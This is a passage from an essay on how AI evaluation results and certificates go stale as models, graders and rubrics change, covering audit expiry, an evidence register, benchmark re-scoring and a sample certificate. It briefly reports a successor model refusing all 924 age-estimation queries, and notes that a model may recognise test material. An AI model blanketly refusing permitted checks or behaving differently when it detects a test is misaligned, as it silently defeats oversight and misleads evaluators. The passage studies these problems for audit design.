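Four years is a long time for a product that its maker may replace within months. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up and varied only the founder's name and university. A year after the first round, two of the four original models were out of service and a third could no longer be accessed the same way. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it had been.

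The successor models also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts. DeepSeek's newer model gave them about €75,000 more than others, up from €31,000 with the old one. The gap for Google's models fell from €32,000 to €21,000. Someone who had concluded in 2025 that such models favour elite founders would still have been right, but none of the figures would have held. Yet New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. Model providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than promised. The study therefore recommends new audits whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals.

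That study used the same test on a model that had changed. Model turnover also limits what evaluators can do after revising a test, because they can run the new version on an old model only while that model is available. OpenAI announced in October that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. After that, outsiders will be able to apply new criteria only to the GPT-4.1 replies they saved.

Replacing a model can also break a safety check without anyone noticing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether models can tell from a voice that the speaker is a child. Partway through the study, OpenAI retired one of the models and offered a successor, which refused all 924 times it was asked whether a child was over 13. A service that treats a refusal as "child" would record no errors with this model,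 and one that treats it as "adult" would get every child wrong. Stewart and colleagues advise treating certification as perishable. A claim that a product meets a safety rule should name the exact model endpoint and the test date, and the tester should repeat the test on a schedule.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies. They think an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, so they want certificates either to expire after a set time or to lapse automatically when a stated condition no longer holds. They recommend a thorough review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a separate review for each new release or serious incident, and continuous monitoring of how a model behaves in public use. They also warn auditors not to overreact,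 and admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new certificate.

One way to handle that uncertainty is to assign the burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools used in building aircraft systems. Under DO-330, an earlier approval lapses after a change unless the applicant shows that the change does not affect what the approval was for. Most AI safety documents instead stay in force until somebody objects.

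### Withdrawing only what a change affects

A rule that every change voids every result would be safe but unworkable. In November 2026 Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposed a more selective method, the Evidence Validity Register. Each record in the register links one piece of evidence to the claim it supports. It contains

- the test, its date, its uncertainty and the person responsible for it;
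- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards;
- a date for review and, if wanted, a date on which the evidence expires;
- the events that would invalidate the evidence, and what to do then;
- the components that the evidence depends on, and how much it depends on each.

When a component changes, the response depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relied on that component. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

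| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant to it | If the component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone has repeated the test, though the evidence can support an existing decision until a set deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved", which is different from "refuted". Whoever authorised the system must then reconsider the authorisation.

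Srivastava invents a customer-service agent that can pay refunds. In 60 forced attempts to pay out more than the permitted amount, a check on the company's server blocked every payment. That evidence depends critically on the model and the check. A major model update would invalidate it, a minor one would call for a retest, and a patch to the agent's instructions would not affect it. Evidence that does not depend on the model remains valid after all three changes.

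The register also has default time limits. An authorisation lasts at most 90 days where harm could be serious and the controls or the evidence are weak, and up to a year where less is at stake.

The register lists the components of the deployed system but not those of the test. To account for revised criteria, evaluators would have to add the grader, the rubric, the set of requests and the limit. It would also help to keep separate records for each language, so that a fault in how the grader reads Hindi invalidates only the Hindi results.

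The method works only for dependencies that somebody has declared, and these probably would not have included the stored positions of VLA-Arena's teapots. As a partial safeguard, Srivastava requires a retest after any change above a patch if a record declares no dependencies, but this does not help when a record declares nine and omits a tenth. The register also does not yet handle many small patches that add up to a large change. Srivastava presents the table as illustrative, and nobody has tested whether the register improves decisions.

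### Keeping what re-scoring needs

Re-scoring usually takes fewer resources than other responses to a revision, but it requires records that many evaluators don't keep. Besides version cards, *Rewarding Success as Risk* recommends that leaderboards log every run with each individual mark, so that anyone can apply a revised grader without running the robots again. VLA-Arena has not re-scored the 26 leaderboard entries that fit its old evaluator. Even good logs don't guarantee an exact replay. The audit could replay a recorded run exactly only on the same type of processor, and had to discard replays made on others.

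*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) is a good example of how to report revisions. It tests AI models with 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds, and its release history states which scores remain comparable. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 each changed how some questions were scored, so their scores are not comparable with those from earlier versions. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, so scores from versions 1.2 through 1.4 can be compared.

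Version 1.4.1 corrected the answer key for a question about how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key gave a minimum of 10 years, following a 2017 review, but the national guideline had reduced this to 5 years in 2020. Nineteen models had answered 5 years and been marked wrong. Epstein re-scored every model's stored answers, which moved each score up or down by 0.7 points.

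Re-scoring could not fix a second set of answers. Each model had also answered the question with the relevant rule in the prompt, but the prompt used the outdated version. Those answers can't show what the models would have done with the correct text, so Epstein listed all 28 as unmeasured.

Other corrections needed new runs. The scoring had rejected correct answers for their wording, such as "the entire limb" when the key was "entire_limb". Epstein gave such questions a fixed list of options and ran every model on them again. After nine of these changes, every model's score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The task was also easier, since models now only had to recognise the answer, and Epstein could not tell how much of the rise, if any, came from this rather than from fairer marking.

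The benchmark also dropped version 1.0's conclusion that leading models measurably fail Australian clinical policy. In version 1.4.1 the best model scores 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein had raised the limit from 90% to 95% after seeing the version 1.2 results, which could have looked like changing the standard to get a preferred verdict, but the report discloses the change and gives the verdict under both limits. The result is undecided under either limit because the interval includes both.

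### A procedure for the 1,000 requests

The evaluators can handle *m*'s spring pass in the same way. They first classify the revision by having specialists reread the six newly flagged replies against the version 1 rubric, without telling them which model wrote the replies or how close it was to the limit. The evaluators then re-score the stored replies under both rubrics and act on the result.

| What the six replies contain | Unsafe under version 1's rubric | Unsafe under version 2 | What happens to the spring pass |
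|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions in Hindi | 14 | 14 | The evaluators withdraw it |
| Partial help, which version 1 allowed | 8 | 14 | It stands, with a note that *m* does not meet version 2 |
| Two full sets of instructions and four cases of partial help | 10 | 14 | It stands with the same note, and the margin falls from 2 to 0 |

If version 2 had only lowered the limit, the pass would also stand with a note.

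In the Hindi case, the release of *m* may be as final as a ruling by Hart's scorer, but the evaluators can still withdraw the certificate and tell the school.

Evaluators will often know that a grader is unreliable before they know whether this affected *m*. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests were in Hindi and that none of the 8 flagged replies was to one of those requests. The specialists need to read only the 100 replies to the Hindi requests, and they can stop if they find a third unsafe one, because that would bring the total to 11, which is over the limit. Until they finish, the school can keep using the chatbot, but nobody should cite the pass as a reason to adopt it elsewhere.

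If version 2 adds requests, gives *m* tools, or removes clues that might reveal the test, the stored replies are not enough to show whether *m* passes, and the evaluators have to run it again. If the developer has already shut *m* down, the evaluators should record "not tested under version 2".

### What re-testing and withdrawal cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A company that updated its system monthly and repeated the audit each time would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. Re-scoring is far cheaper. The whole VLA-Arena audit, including thousands of new robot runs, took 63 hours of GPU time.

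There can also be too few testers to carry out the new tests in time, in which case an expiry date does little for security. In July 2026, two months before FIPS 140-2 validations were due to become historical, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review for the new standard and 234 more in laboratory testing. It told companies whose new module was still awaiting validation that they could switch to it early or keep the historical one, but had to record either choice as a risk.

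A less obvious problem with frequent re-runs is that a model can lose its pass by chance. Suppose that *m*'s long-run rate of unsafe replies is 0.8%, within the limit of 1%. A fresh run of 1,000 requests would still produce more than 10 unsafe replies about 18% of the time. If the evaluators re-ran the test every year and withdrew the pass after any failure, *m* would have only a 36% chance of keeping it through five re-runs, even if nothing about it had changed. A school could hardly plan around such a pass, and developers would have good reason to avoid retesting.

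The evaluators could instead withdraw the pass only if a re-run gave clear evidence of a rate above 1%. With 1,000 requests, that takes at least 18 unsafe replies. A model with a rate of 0.8% would then lose its pass in fewer than one run in 500. But a model with a rate of 1.5% would keep its pass about three times in four. That may be tolerable for bad homework advice and is surely not for weapons instructions. A compromise is to suspend new uses when a re-run finds 11 to 17 unsafe replies, and to send more requests before deciding. (This caution applies only to new samples. When specialists find six sets of instructions in the old replies, the evaluators know that the original count was wrong.)

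### A model certificate

Much of the trouble over old passes comes from deciding these matters after the criteria have changed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on AI tests, asks evaluators to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider a test, such as saturation or a leak of its questions into training data. A certificate can do the same for a single result. If the six disputed replies gave only partial help, the certificate for *m* might read as follows by autumn:

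> On 14 April 2026, *m* met version 1 of the harmful-request evaluation. The version 1 grader marked 8 of its 1,000 replies unsafe, and the limit is 10. The long-run rate of unsafe replies could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. This result applies to build 3.2 of *m* with system prompt 7, without tools or an outside filter. It covers single written requests in English, Spanish and Hindi, not longer conversations, and it does not show that *m* is suitable for any particular use. Specialists have checked the grader in English and Spanish but not in Hindi, the language of 100 requests. *m* may recognise some requests as test material. The evaluators will withdraw this certificate if they find that more than 10 of the replies were unsafe under the version 1 rubric. Nobody may rely on it for new uses after 14 April 2027, or after any change to the build or the system prompt, until the evaluators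 have tested *m* again. The developer must report such changes before making them. If the evaluators revise the rubric or the limit, they will add a note here within 30 days. They will keep all 1,000 replies for five years. Note of 9 October 2026: Specialists have now read the 100 Hindi replies and found none unsafe under the version 1 rubric. Version 2, in force since 1 October, also counts partial help as unsafe. Under version 2, 14 of the same 1,000 replies are unsafe, so *m* does not meet version 2, but its version 1 result stands.
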